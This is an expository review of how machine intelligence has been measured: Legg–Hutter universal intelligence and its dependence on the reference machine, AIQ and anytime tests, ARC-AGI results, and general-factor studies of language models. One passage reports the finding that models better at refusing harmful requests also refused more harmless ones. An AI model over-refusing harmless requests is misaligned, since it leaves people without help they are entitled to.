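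Now suppose AIXI uses this prior. While it follows the policy, the new environment and the original mixture predict the same observations, so AIXI never gets evidence against the threat. Suppose the new environment has about 99% of the weight, the original mixture has about 1%, and the most an agent can earn is 1. AIXI then expects to earn less than 0.01 by deviating, so it will do nothing for as long as it expects to earn more than that by doing nothing.

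Three results follow:

- AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Choose a policy that scores terribly under the original prior, and give AIXI a prior that makes it imitate that policy.
- Leaving AIXI alone and rigging the test has the same effect. Put nearly all the weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum.
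- Any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Under the prior built around "do nothing", AIXI gets the highest score, and doing nothing scores almost as much. (That highest score may itself be low.)

Prediction avoids this problem because a predictor sees the next bit whatever it guesses. An agent, however, may never learn that an action is harmless if it never tries it. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, AIXI earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, but its prior favours a policy that gets only every third bit right. AIXI sticks to that policy and does worse than it would by tossing a coin. Forcing it to explore more would help, although some of that exploration would be very dangerous. More exploration would not fix the score, since a tester could still choose a prior that favours a bad agent.

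### Looking for a natural machine

Legg and Hutter suggest limiting the complexity of the reference machine, which is meant to rule out contrived machines like those in these proofs. But simple machines also give some environments more weight than others. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) explain that a machine resembling the programming language Lisp would give more weight to environments that are easy to describe with lists, while one resembling Prolog would do the same for logical rules. Very simple machines would emphasise small abstract puzzles like those in some IQ tests. A more complex machine could include three-dimensional space and elementary physics, which would make the test closer to real life. Legg and Veness say there is no canonical machine, but they expect the choice to matter less with fairly natural machines and typical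 learning programs than it does in the worst case.

Müller tried to define naturalness mathematically, but his method failed. The machine that prints the coin tosses can imitate an ordinary one after reading a single extra bit, but an ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate it. Perhaps unnatural machines are generally hard to imitate, so Müller imagined feeding random bits to a universal machine, which would keep turning into other universal machines. A machine's naturalness would be the share of time the process spent as that machine in the long run, if that share were stable. Müller proved that no such stable shares exist, because there are endless chains of machines, each very likely to turn into the next, and the process can follow one of them forever.

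The method does work for some restricted sets of machines. But systematically renaming the outputs of the machines in one of these sets gives another set that works equally well, and Müller argues that no method can remove this ambiguity. Exchanging the 2-bit and 6-bit environments was a renaming of this kind, so even with a successful theory of natural machines, we might not know which of the two rankings is right.

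*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes the universe itself as the reference machine, and measures a message's complexity by the volume of the smallest machine that can compute it. This would give everyone in our universe the same answer, but finding the smallest machine seems no easier than finding the shortest program. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) observes that choosing a machine amounts to choosing a way of encoding other machines as input, and that it is easier to argue that an encoding is natural than that a machine is. This makes the choice clearer but leaves it open. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) only rules out classes of machines that allow arbitrary weights as unsuited to induction.

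Another proposal is to accept only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine. Leike and Hutter object that we would then have to choose the standard. A limit on translator length would exclude machines that favour a complicated policy, but their figures suggest it could easily admit one that favours doing nothing. When the threshold for deviating is 0.001, the machine that makes AIXI expect hell if it deviates needs at most 10 extra bits to run ordinary programs. The translator in the other direction has to describe the favoured policy, but "do nothing" has a very short description.

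### Letting environments vote

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) drops the weighted sum. Alexander objects that almost all environments have descriptions longer than 100 bits, but the rest determine almost the whole score. The figure of 100 depends on the machine, but Hibbard had already noted that on any machine, a finite number of environments determines all but a tiny part of the score. Hibbard also questioned the use of Occam's razor here. We prefer short programs as answers, but the programs in an intelligence test are the questions, and longer ones are arguably harder.

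In Alexander's system, each environment votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it. A lead of 10,000 counts the same as a lead of 0.00001, which avoids comparing rewards across environments. The system requires both agents and environments to be deterministic.

Alexander wants a rule for counting the votes in which a unanimous vote wins and the group's preference between two candidates depends only on how voters rank those two. Arrow's theorem says that with finitely many voters and at least three candidates (the third here is "equally intelligent"), only a dictatorship satisfies both conditions. The dictator would be a single environment that decides every comparison. That would be a poor test, because for any agent, there is another that earns the same reward there by replaying the same actions and ignoring everything it observes.

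With infinitely many voters, there are other solutions. Each uses a *free ultrafilter*, which we can think of as a list of winning blocs of environments. For any set of environments, either that set or the set of all the others is a winning bloc. Adding environments to a winning bloc produces another winning bloc, and the environments that two winning blocs share also form a winning bloc. No single environment is a winning bloc. These rules guarantee that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.

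Mathematicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist, but also that nobody can exhibit one. The choice of ultrafilter is also as arbitrary as the choice of machine. If A wins in every even-numbered environment and B in every odd-numbered one, the ultrafilter must make either the even or the odd numbers a winning bloc, and that choice alone decides which agent is ranked as more intelligent. Alexander accepts that different electorates will produce different rankings, and suggests that they may measure different types of intelligence.

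The vote also overcorrects for the bias towards simple environments. No finite set of environments is a winning bloc in a free ultrafilter, so if each environment votes once, all those with descriptions of up to 100 bits could vote against an agent without changing the result. An agent could therefore fail in every environment simple enough for anyone to test and still win.

### Stating the choice openly

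Chollet (2019) argues that every measure of intelligence assumes a range of tasks and some prior knowledge, so its designers should state both. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills within such a range, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Suppose two programs solve mazes equally well, the first after practising on ten thousand mazes and the second after ten. The second has done far more with its experience, but the comparison would be unfair if it came with a built-in maze solver.

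Chollet therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's absolute scale and considers a human frame of reference necessary. To compare machines and people fairly, he argues, a test should assume only knowledge close to what humans are born with, and his benchmark, ARC, follows this rule. His formal definition also relies on a fixed universal machine and on subjective task values, so his approach makes the arbitrary choices explicit but doesn't remove them.

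Legg and Hutter answer that tests based on people cover only the abilities we think matter for human intelligence. They argue that computation is a better foundation because every proposed model of it has turned out to have the same power, which suggests that it isn't the product of any one culture. This is a good argument for their set of environments, since every universal machine can compute the same ones, but it doesn't justify the weights, which differ from one machine to another. Each machine also defines a different AIXI, and some of these would score near the bottom on another machine's scale. Genewein and colleagues still describe universal AI as the theoretically well-understood endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence.

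Some universalists don't see this as a defect. Solomonoff thought algorithmic probability needed a subjective element, because an objective machine would contain no prior information. A subjective element is reasonable for an agent that has to start from some beliefs, but less reasonable for a scale meant to compare agents with different beliefs.

The strictest way to be objective is to keep only the conclusions that hold on every machine, which *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes as standard practice in algorithmic information theory. No ranking of one agent above another meets this standard. Leike and Hutter prove that no policy does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some, because there is always an environment that rewards the second and punishes the first. A universal prior can give that environment almost all the weight, so no agent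 beats another under every universal prior.

The measure is still objective relative to a stated machine, because once testers have fixed the machine, an agent's score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the agent. Testers can also state a range of machines and report only the rankings that hold across it. If two agents score 0.5 and 0.1, their order stays the same on any machine whose description lengths differ from the original's by at most 1 bit, because the ratio of their scores is 5, which is more than 4. At 2 bits, the theorem guarantees this only if the ratio is more than 16. These are worst-case limits. Ordinary machines may agree far more often, and testers can check this by scoring the same agents on several of them.

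## What happened when such tests were given to machines and people?

Programs could pass intelligence tests long before they were considered intelligent. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a program of about 960 lines, written as an undergraduate project, that averaged 96 on twelve IQ tests. The average person scores about 100.

The program looks for keywords such as "number" and "sequence" to identify the type of question and then tries a fixed set of rules. Given 3, 6, 12, 24, it finds that each number is double the last and answers 48. It also has a list of words for puzzles such as "wi..nt", where the same two letters must end one word and begin another ("se" gives "wise" and "sent"). Sanghi and Dowe retyped most of the questions in a format the program could read. For questions it couldn't handle, including all those with pictures, they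 gave it the average mark for guessing, which is a quarter of a mark when there are four options.

The program scored between 95 and 112.5 on eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, but only 59 and 60 on two others. It did worst on general knowledge and language.

This is a failure of measurement invariance. A person who scores 96 can almost certainly hold a conversation and learn a new card game, and the program can do neither. Psychologists can draw conclusions about people from a few number series because people who do well on them tend to do well elsewhere. There was no reason to expect this of a program that contains rules for number series and little else. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) adds that psychologists have spent over a century refining these tests for humans, and that the tests assume many things that nearly all humans share.

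The psychologist Douglas Detterman had proposed a new set of IQ tests for computers. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo agreed that psychologists could find questions that the average person passes and the 2003 program fails. But they expected programs to catch up, so the questions would need replacing year after year. They compared this approach to CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters websites use to keep out automated visitors. CAPTCHAs separate people from current machines but are not considered a measure of intelligence.

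Another option is to rate questions without using human results. Hernández-Orallo had done this in the 1990s with the C-test, which consists of letter series rated by description length and running time. For example, "a, d, g, j" continues with m and has a difficulty of 9. "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" continues with g and has a difficulty of 12 because it interleaves two patterns, one going forwards two letters at a time and the other going backwards one at a time.

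People's scores on the C-test correlated strongly with their IQ scores, which is good evidence that the two tests measure much the same thing in people. But the 2003 program could score slightly better than people on this test too, so rating difficulty without human data didn't make the test measure the same thing in people and machines. The length of the shortest program that generates a pattern may be a fair guide to how hard the pattern is to discover, but not to how hard the problem is for a solver that already contains the right rule.

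Dowe and Hernández-Orallo still think that a question's difficulty has to be derived from theory when the subjects are machines. Psychologists usually call a question hard if few people in a representative sample can answer it. There is no representative sample of machines, and a programmer can easily write a program that fails easy questions and answers hard ones.

### Random programs as environments

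Legg and Veness turned universal intelligence into a practical test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They generate random programs, treat each as an environment, and average the agent's rewards:

$$\text{AIQ}(\pi) = \frac{R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_N}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of sampled programs, and $R_i$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ earns in one trial with the $i$-th program. The formula has no weights because the sampling already draws short programs more often, with each extra bit halving the chance of drawing a particular program. Sampling also avoids computing description lengths, which is extremely slow. Finding the difficulty of a single 15-symbol program for the C-test meant running over 2 trillion programs.

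The reference machine runs BF, a programming language with only eight symbols. At each step, the test gives the program the agent's latest and earlier actions. It then runs the program and reads the first output symbol as the reward and the next as the observation. Legg and Veness added an instruction that produces random symbols, and they discarded any program that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a turn. One random bit decides whether to reverse the sign of every reward, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.

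They tested six agents. In episodes of 100,000 steps, the scores rose in this order:

| Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|
| Random | Acts at random |
| Freq | Usually takes the action with the best average reward so far and ignores its observations |
| Q(0) | Learns how much reward to expect in the long run from each action after each observation |
| Q(λ) | Does the same, but also credits rewards to earlier actions |
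| HLQ(λ) | Works like Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | Learns to predict its environment and simulates possible futures before acting |

Legg and Veness had expected this order. In shorter episodes, MC-AIXI, an approximation of AIXI, fell in the ranking because it learns slowly, while the other agents stayed in the same order. Its score rose consistently when it simulated more futures. Basing its predictions on more of the past seemed to stop helping beyond a certain point.

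Legg and Veness then varied the machine by changing the number of symbols on its tape from 5 to 2, 10 and 20, using more of the output for observations, swapping the positions of the observation and the reward, and allowing more computation per turn. None of this made a qualitative difference, although the agents took longer to learn when there were more possible actions and observations. This is encouraging, but all these machines are variants of BF. The more serious worry is that a machine resembling Lisp or Prolog would favour different agents, and Legg and Veness accept that they have provided only one data point.

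Vadinský (2018), in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, replicated only part of the result. Scores were similar to the original ones for Freq and the three versions of Q-learning (the agents with Q in their names), but different for MC-AIXI. Changing the number of possible actions also had some effect, contrary to the original report. Vadinský considers the test reliable overall but suspects it is too simple to reveal larger differences between agents.

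Later results fit that suspicion. *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Zeman, 2024) tested two newer methods that train neural networks through reward. With enough training, both reached about the same maximum score as classical Q-learning, which dates from 1989. *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Dvorák, 2025) applied the same test to a version of Q-learning that uses neural networks.

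The ranking Legg and Veness obtained is weak evidence that AIQ measures intelligence. Most of the agents are improved versions of the one before, so almost any test of learning from reward would probably rank them this way. Suppose this ranking had a 90% chance of appearing if AIQ measures general intelligence, and an 80% chance if it measures only how quickly agents pick up short, repetitive patterns. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should then raise the probability of the first from 50% to only 53%. Legg and Veness also chose the agents' settings by trying many settings on the test itself. They say that no experiment can confirm that an intelligence test is correct, only that the theory behaves as expected when approximated.

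### People against Q-learning

A comparison between people and machines is more informative because its result could easily be unexpected. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) designed a test for any subject, biological or artificial, of any speed or level of ability. They call it an *anytime* test because testers can stop at any point and still get a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. The test also adapts its environments to the subject's level.

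The test can use only environments where an agent that acts at random earns zero on average and where an agent can always influence its rewards. The second requirement excludes environments like Leike and Hutter's hell.

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, gave a simplified prototype of such a test to 20 people and to Q-learning. The subject moves around a random network of cells with two other characters, Good and Evil, which both repeat the same fixed sequence of moves. Good leaves positive rewards in the cells it visits, and Evil leaves negative ones. To do well, the subject has to work out which is which, predict where Good will go next, and get there. The test has seven environments of 3 to 9 cells and 350 moves in total, which the researchers expected to take a person about 20 minutes.

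The human participants were doctoral students and staff from a university department. They saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, because a skull for Evil, for example, would have given them a hint. Q-learning was tested in the same environments and received the same information, presented as a list of each cell's contents. The researchers had tried 400 combinations of settings for it and kept the best.

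On a scale from −1 to 1, people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259. The difference was not statistically significant, and the size of the network didn't change this. A sample of 20 people can't prove that the two are equal, but a large human lead is unlikely. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from a human lead of about 0.05 to a Q-learning lead of about 0.09.

The researchers had hoped for a large lead for people over the algorithm. *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (Insa Cabrera, 2011), a master's thesis from the same project, lists two checks on the test. A standard algorithm should get coherent results, and the gap between people and the algorithm should match the real difference in intelligence. The test passed the first check. *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2012) reports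 that Q-learning differed from simpler programs by a reasonable amount and that its rewards depended on difficulty as the theory predicts. In the comparison with people, rewards fell for both as environments became more complex, with correlations of −0.26 for people and −0.44 for Q-learning. So the test gave sensible results within each group but, like IQ tests, failed to put the two groups on a common scale.

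The researchers blamed both the test and the theory. The prototype was small enough for Q-learning to record much of what could happen. Good and Evil never reacted to the subject, and people couldn't carry what they learned from one environment to the next. But in 2011 they suspected a deeper problem with the theory, which gives more weight to environments with short descriptions. They argued that this weighting makes rich interaction practically impossible, and they wanted more weight on environments that reward social skills and the gradual build-up of knowledge.

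Legg and Veness blame the prototype's departure from the theory, since its environments don't come from a universal machine. They suspect that simple random patterns suit algorithms better than people. They may be right, but their own environments might not suit people any better. In a sample they looked at, extremely short programs weren't very interesting, and many programs of about 30 symbols seemed incomprehensible.

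Whatever caused the tie, the researchers regarded it as a failure only because they were already sure that people are more intelligent than Q-learning. This is a reasonable way to check a new instrument, just as physicists would reject a thermometer that showed ice as hotter than boiling water. But it made human judgement the standard for a measure intended to do without it. Legg and Hutter could avoid this by repeating that they don't know where people would rank on their scale, but then no human score could count for or against the measure.

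### Scales that start from people

Several newer measures openly use people as their standard. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines artificial general intelligence as matching "the cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. It adapts tests from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad and narrow abilities. It then combines the results into a score from 0% to 100%. Testing many abilities separately makes it harder for a program like the one from 2003 to do well by mastering a few types of question.

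But psychologists identified these abilities from correlations among people, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo warn that such correlations may not hold for machines. Among people, skill at arithmetic is a fairly poor guide to general intelligence and skill at completing series is a very good one, yet simple programs can do both. The scale also ends at 100%, so it can't distinguish two systems that outperform an educated adult in everything it covers.

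Measuring tasks by how long they take people gives a scale with a higher ceiling. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. If a model completes 90% of one-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 10% of 64-hour tasks, its *time horizon* is eight hours. A horizon could reach a year or more, but timing people on year-long tasks would be very expensive, and there is no human time for a task that nobody has completed. The horizon also depends on which tasks are chosen. Multiplying two 100-digit numbers by hand takes hours, so a very small program would have a long time horizon for arithmetic.

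Chollet's ARC puzzles show how quickly machines can reach the top of a test's scale. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small interactive worlds with no stated rules or goal. Scores depend on how many actions a player takes compared with human testers. People could solve every world, but the leading AI systems scored below 1%.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for the two models. Replays showed that models often understood the immediate effect of an action but misunderstood how the world as a whole worked. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra had reached 62.7% by September. ARC Prize's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, let Astra keep whatever notes it chose as it played.

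EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that the same model scored 99.9% with different software, called a Provider Adapter. The lower-scoring run used the maximum reasoning setting, so a lack of effort doesn't explain its result. If an agent is whatever chooses actions based on its history, then the model and its software together form the agent. The two scores then belong to different agents, and neither describes the model alone.

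Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100% with an adapter. On ARC-AGI-2, an older set of visual puzzles, the winning score in the annual competition rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. This looks like the cycle that Dowe and Hernández-Orallo predicted in 2012, in which testers must keep replacing questions that machines have learned to answer. The comparison with CAPTCHAs is a little unfair, because working out the rules of an unfamiliar world is more impressive than reading distorted letters. But once several systems score close to 100%, the benchmark can no longer show which is most capable.

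A perfect score on this scale doesn't mean that a model outperforms people on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave six models real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, even though the two models in the title lead its index of AI capabilities. One organisation's tasks are a narrow sample, and its standard is a human one, but this study compares test scores with performance outside the test, which a ranking of six learning programs can't do.

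## Do different abilities rise and fall together?

A single score summarizes agents' abilities well only if agents that are better at one thing are usually better at others. This is true of people. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that scores on very different mental tests all correlated positively, and he proposed that one hidden variable, general intelligence, caused the correlations. Researchers have since looked for the same pattern in animals and, with far more data, in language models.

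### The factor model

In Spearman's model, agent $i$'s score on test $j$ is $x_{ij} = \lambda_j g_i + e_{ij}$, where $g_i$ is the agent's level of the general factor, $\lambda_j$ is the test's loading on that factor, and $e_{ij}$ is variation specific to that test.

We can put the factor and all the scores on scales with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the specific parts are unrelated to the factor and to one another, two tests have only the factor in common, and their correlation is the product of their loadings:

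$$r_{jk} = \lambda_j \lambda_k$$

Suppose tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and puzzles have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Vocabulary then correlates 0.72 with arithmetic and 0.63 with puzzles, and arithmetic correlates 0.56 with puzzles. The factor accounts for the square of each loading, or 81%, 64% and 49% of the variation in the three tests. Researchers start with the correlations and work back to the loadings. For example, the squared loading of vocabulary is 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81.

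Three tests provide only a weak check of the model, because three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations. Adding a fourth test makes the check stronger. If its loading is 0.6, it should correlate 0.54, 0.48 and 0.42 with the others. If it correlates 0.60 with puzzles instead of 0.42, those two tests share something the others lack, and the model needs another factor.

Percentages for the general factor are easy to misread because researchers calculate them in different ways. Some report its share of all the variation in scores. Others report its share of *common variance*, the variation that the tests have in common, which gives a higher figure. Still others use the *first principal component*, the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation. With four tests, this component accounts for at least a quarter of the variation even if the tests are unrelated.

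### General factors in language models

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) collected the test scores of 3,862 language models and removed near-copies, leaving 591. Scores on the 12 tests were all positively correlated with one another, with a mean correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 among people. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores, compared with 40% to 50% among people.

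Part of this difference comes from measurement. Language models don't get tired, so they can answer thousands of questions, and their scores contain little noise. Noise lowers correlations as follows:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\rho_j\, \rho_k}$$

Here $\rho$ is a test's reliability, the share of its variation that isn't noise. Ilić and Gignac put typical reliability at 0.97 for their tests of models and probably 0.75 to 0.80 for human tests in practice. Without noise, the mean correlation would be about 0.75 for the models and 0.61 for people, so noise explains a little under half of the gap between them. The models' tests were also fairly similar to one another, and none measured spatial ability.

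Most of those models were small, and all are now old, but the pattern has persisted. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on 10 benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyses the 96 entries on a July 2026 leaderboard that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. The mean correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the variation. Both analyses use scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, so they are not fully independent.

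Creative abilities also rise and fall together. *AGC-Bench* (2026), a creativity benchmark, finds that one factor accounts for 81.5% of the variation in 83 models' scores across six domains. The factor remained after statistically adjusting for fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, so reasoning alone doesn't explain it.

If one factor dominates, benchmarks for different abilities should rank models similarly. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of them. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks agreed with rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as well as with rankings on other reasoning benchmarks. These benchmarks therefore have convergent validity but little discriminant validity, meaning they do little to distinguish reasoning from knowledge.

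Unlike capability benchmarks, safety benchmarks often ranked models differently from one another, even when they were meant to measure the same thing. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A general factor for capability therefore doesn't cover everything we might want from a model.

Desai and colleagues also found that a shared scoring format predicted the correlation between two benchmarks better than a shared concept did (standardised effects of 0.275 and 0.138). Some of the general factor could therefore be skill at common question types. Overlapping content may also add to the general factor, since Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of the benchmarks they reviewed reused data from existing ones.

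In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 4,000 models' answers to individual questions from six benchmarks. They compared six possible factor structures and preferred one where each answer depends on a general factor and a separate factor for its benchmark. But no structure explained all the correlations between questions, and the more flexible ones could fit well even when the researchers assigned questions to benchmarks at random. The general factor seems well supported, but the benchmarks' names are a poor guide to what else the questions have in common. Many of the models were modified copies of a few originals, so the sample contains far fewer than 4,000 independent cases.

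Ranking models by the general factor instead of their leaderboard scores also changes which ones lead. Hardy and colleagues found that about 90% of the top tenth stayed there, but only one model from the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. Small differences between top models deserve caution, and Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of benchmark designers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

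### Is the factor only size or age?

The simplest explanation for a general factor in language models is that some models are bigger than others. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. In the 2024 sample, size correlated at 0.54 with the general factor.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examined whether abilities rise and fall together across 4,395 models and 19 tasks. The mean correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's size, so size explains part of the correlation but leaves much of it unexplained.

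Kearns draws a stronger conclusion, that the general factor is an illusion created by model size. An ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the common variance. The *structured capabilities model*, which includes each AI model's size and assumes that scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve, found three main factors, which explained 41%, 36% and 14%.

However, the S-shaped curve broke up the dominant factor even without any information about size, giving almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%). All three factors also correlate with size, and the new model's advantage in predicting scores on unseen tasks could easily be chance ($p = 0.64$). This argument therefore doesn't refute the general factor. But if changing the scale of the scores can turn one large factor into three, the number of factors depends partly on how testers choose to express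 the results.

Companies seldom publish the size of their newest models, so Zhu used release dates. Dates accounted for about half of the variation in the first factor, because newer models tend to be better at nearly everything. After Zhu adjusted for date, the factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the sample was small enough that the true drop could be zero.

Krakauer (2026) argues in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the general factor has weakened as developers have built models that specialise in reasoning. On four benchmarks, the first principal component explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% for the next six months and 64% for the period after. But these groups contained only eight, seven and four models. With four models and four tests, the first component would usually explain more than half of the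 variation even if the scores were random, so the 64% is very weak evidence of a decline.

Krakauer's analysis of 19 models on five benchmarks is more reliable. Removing the trend over time lowered the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. Comparing old models with new ones therefore seems to inflate the general factor, but models of the same age still tend to be good or bad at many things.

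### What one number misses

Four of the 12 benchmarks in Zhu's analysis are economic, meaning they imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps. Zhu used two methods to test whether these four benchmarks measure anything a general score misses, and got opposite answers.

A structural test found no separate economic factor. A predictive test hid the scores on one economic benchmark and estimated them from the scores on the other eleven. The average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation in the hidden ones, and three factors explained 81%, a small improvement but probably not due to chance. The three factors did better with linear methods, which fitted best, but the average did better with methods based on decision trees.

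Both answers can be right, because patterns much too weak to pass the structural test can still improve a prediction. The test counts a factor only if it is stronger than the factors that appear in random data, which is a demanding standard with 96 cases. The three factors also helped predict most of the non-economic benchmarks, so the additional information isn't specifically economic. Since the average leaves almost a quarter of the variation unexplained, two models with the same average can still differ noticeably at paid work.

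Training can also improve one ability while weakening another. Hardy and colleagues separated the general factor from the factors specific to each benchmark. Models trained to follow instructions scored much higher on the factor specific to an instruction-following benchmark but lower on the one specific to an informal reasoning benchmark, though the drop was much less consistent than the gain.

### Other animals

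Researchers have also found evidence of general factors in animals. In *The evolution of general intelligence*, Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2016) reviewed animal research and concluded that recent studies of rodents and primates are consistent with general intelligence. Ilić and Gignac cite reports of a general factor in orangutans, dogs and deer. This matters for a non-anthropomorphic measure because it suggests that abilities can be correlated without human schooling or the text that language models learn from.

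Inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a tempting but wrong response, doesn't fit the pattern well. If it were one ability, an animal that can wait for a larger reward should also be good at going around a transparent barrier instead of reaching straight for the food behind it. But in dogs, scores on different tests of inhibitory control often correlate weakly or not at all. The tests may be noisy, or they may also depend on things like hunger or experience with glass. Either way, such weak correlations make it hard to argue that a general ability explains success on these tests.

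Burkart and colleagues accept that a general factor does not prove general intelligence. They think researchers still need to validate that interpretation, particularly in primates, and they propose ways to test it. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) object more fundamentally in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, a commentary on the review. They consider the factor a statistical abstraction and not a cognitive trait, so asking how it evolved may be a mistake. Similarly, people with long arms tend to have long legs and large feet. A "general size factor" would summarise this pattern very well, but it would not be what makes the limbs grow. Growth hormone, many genes and childhood nutrition affect all of them.

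The objection does not change the correlations. A general factor can still help predict how an animal will do on a new test, even if the factor is not part of the animal's mind.

### Four explanations for the same correlations

The most direct explanation is that one shared ability contributes to every task. Spearman thought of this ability as mental energy, and later psychologists have suggested that it is the speed or efficiency of the brain.

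Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that many small, overlapping abilities could produce the same pattern. Suppose a mind has a thousand small abilities that are unrelated to one another. Each test uses a random selection of them, and the score is their sum. If one test uses a fraction $p_j$ of the abilities and another uses $p_k$, they will have a fraction of about $p_j p_k$ in common, which gives a correlation of

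$$r_{jk} \approx \frac{p_j p_k}{\sqrt{p_j\, p_k}} = \sqrt{p_j\, p_k}.$$

If three tests use 81%, 64% and 49% of the abilities, their pairwise correlations are 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. The example with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 has the same correlations, but here there is no general ability.

Abilities could also strengthen one another as they develop, which psychologists call *mutualism*. A child who reads well learns more words and can follow a mathematics textbook, and better mathematics then helps with science. The abilities may start out unrelated and become correlated later.

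Krakauer adds that, for language models, the correlations may come from shared training data and general progress. Developers train their models on overlapping internet text. If one developer uses more text and computing power than another, its model will probably be better at most things people write about.

Thomson's example shows that correlations measured at one time can't distinguish these explanations. Experiments could, and language models are unusually good subjects for them. Researchers can train hundreds of small models from scratch, choose each one's training data, test the models throughout training and disable parts of them afterwards.

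| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| One shared ability | Disabling one mechanism lowers every score, and tests with higher loadings fall further |
| Many overlapping abilities | Disabling different parts lowers different groups of scores, and no single part affects them all |
| Mutual strengthening | Correlations are weak early in training and grow later, and extra practice at one ability speeds up learning of others |
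| Common data and scale | Correlations almost disappear among models with the same size, data and computing budget |

Several of these explanations could be partly true. Some correlation remains after adjusting for size or date, which suggests that scale doesn't fully explain it. However, size and date only roughly reflect the amount and quality of training, so a better adjustment might remove more of the correlation. Instruction training had opposite effects on two benchmarks, which is some evidence against a single ability that explains everything, although these models also differed in other ways.

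### Economies and astronomy

Grace asked whether we tend to get agents that predict economies well but not astronomical events. We can certainly build one by giving a program only economic data. IBM's Watson is a more impressive specialist. After it beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, the psychologist Douglas Detterman argued that it would probably do poorly on reasoning tasks, as Ilić and Gignac recount.

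General language models are much less likely to be this uneven. They learn from text about both subjects, and models that score higher on one kind of benchmark usually score higher on others. The benchmark evidence is indirect, because it comes from tasks like exam questions, programming and office work. None of the studies compared forecasts of economies with forecasts of astronomical events.

The answer also depends on which agents we include. Suppose five general models score 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 in both economics and astronomy. We then add specialists in pairs, one scoring 9 in economics and 3 in astronomy, and the other the reverse.

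| Agents in the sample | Correlation between economics and astronomy |
|---|---|
| Five general models | 1.00 |
| The same five and two specialists | 0.38 |
| The same five and four specialists | 0.05 |
| The same five and ten specialists | −0.38 |

The general models are identical in every row. A researcher who studied only them would conclude that the two abilities always go together, but with the largest sample would conclude that being good at one usually means being worse at the other. Language-model leaderboards mostly list systems that developers meant to be general, and leave out weather models, chess programs and trading algorithms. The strong general factors found in leaderboard data therefore describe only one family of systems. A sample of all the prediction software in use would include many more specialists and would probably have a much weaker general factor.

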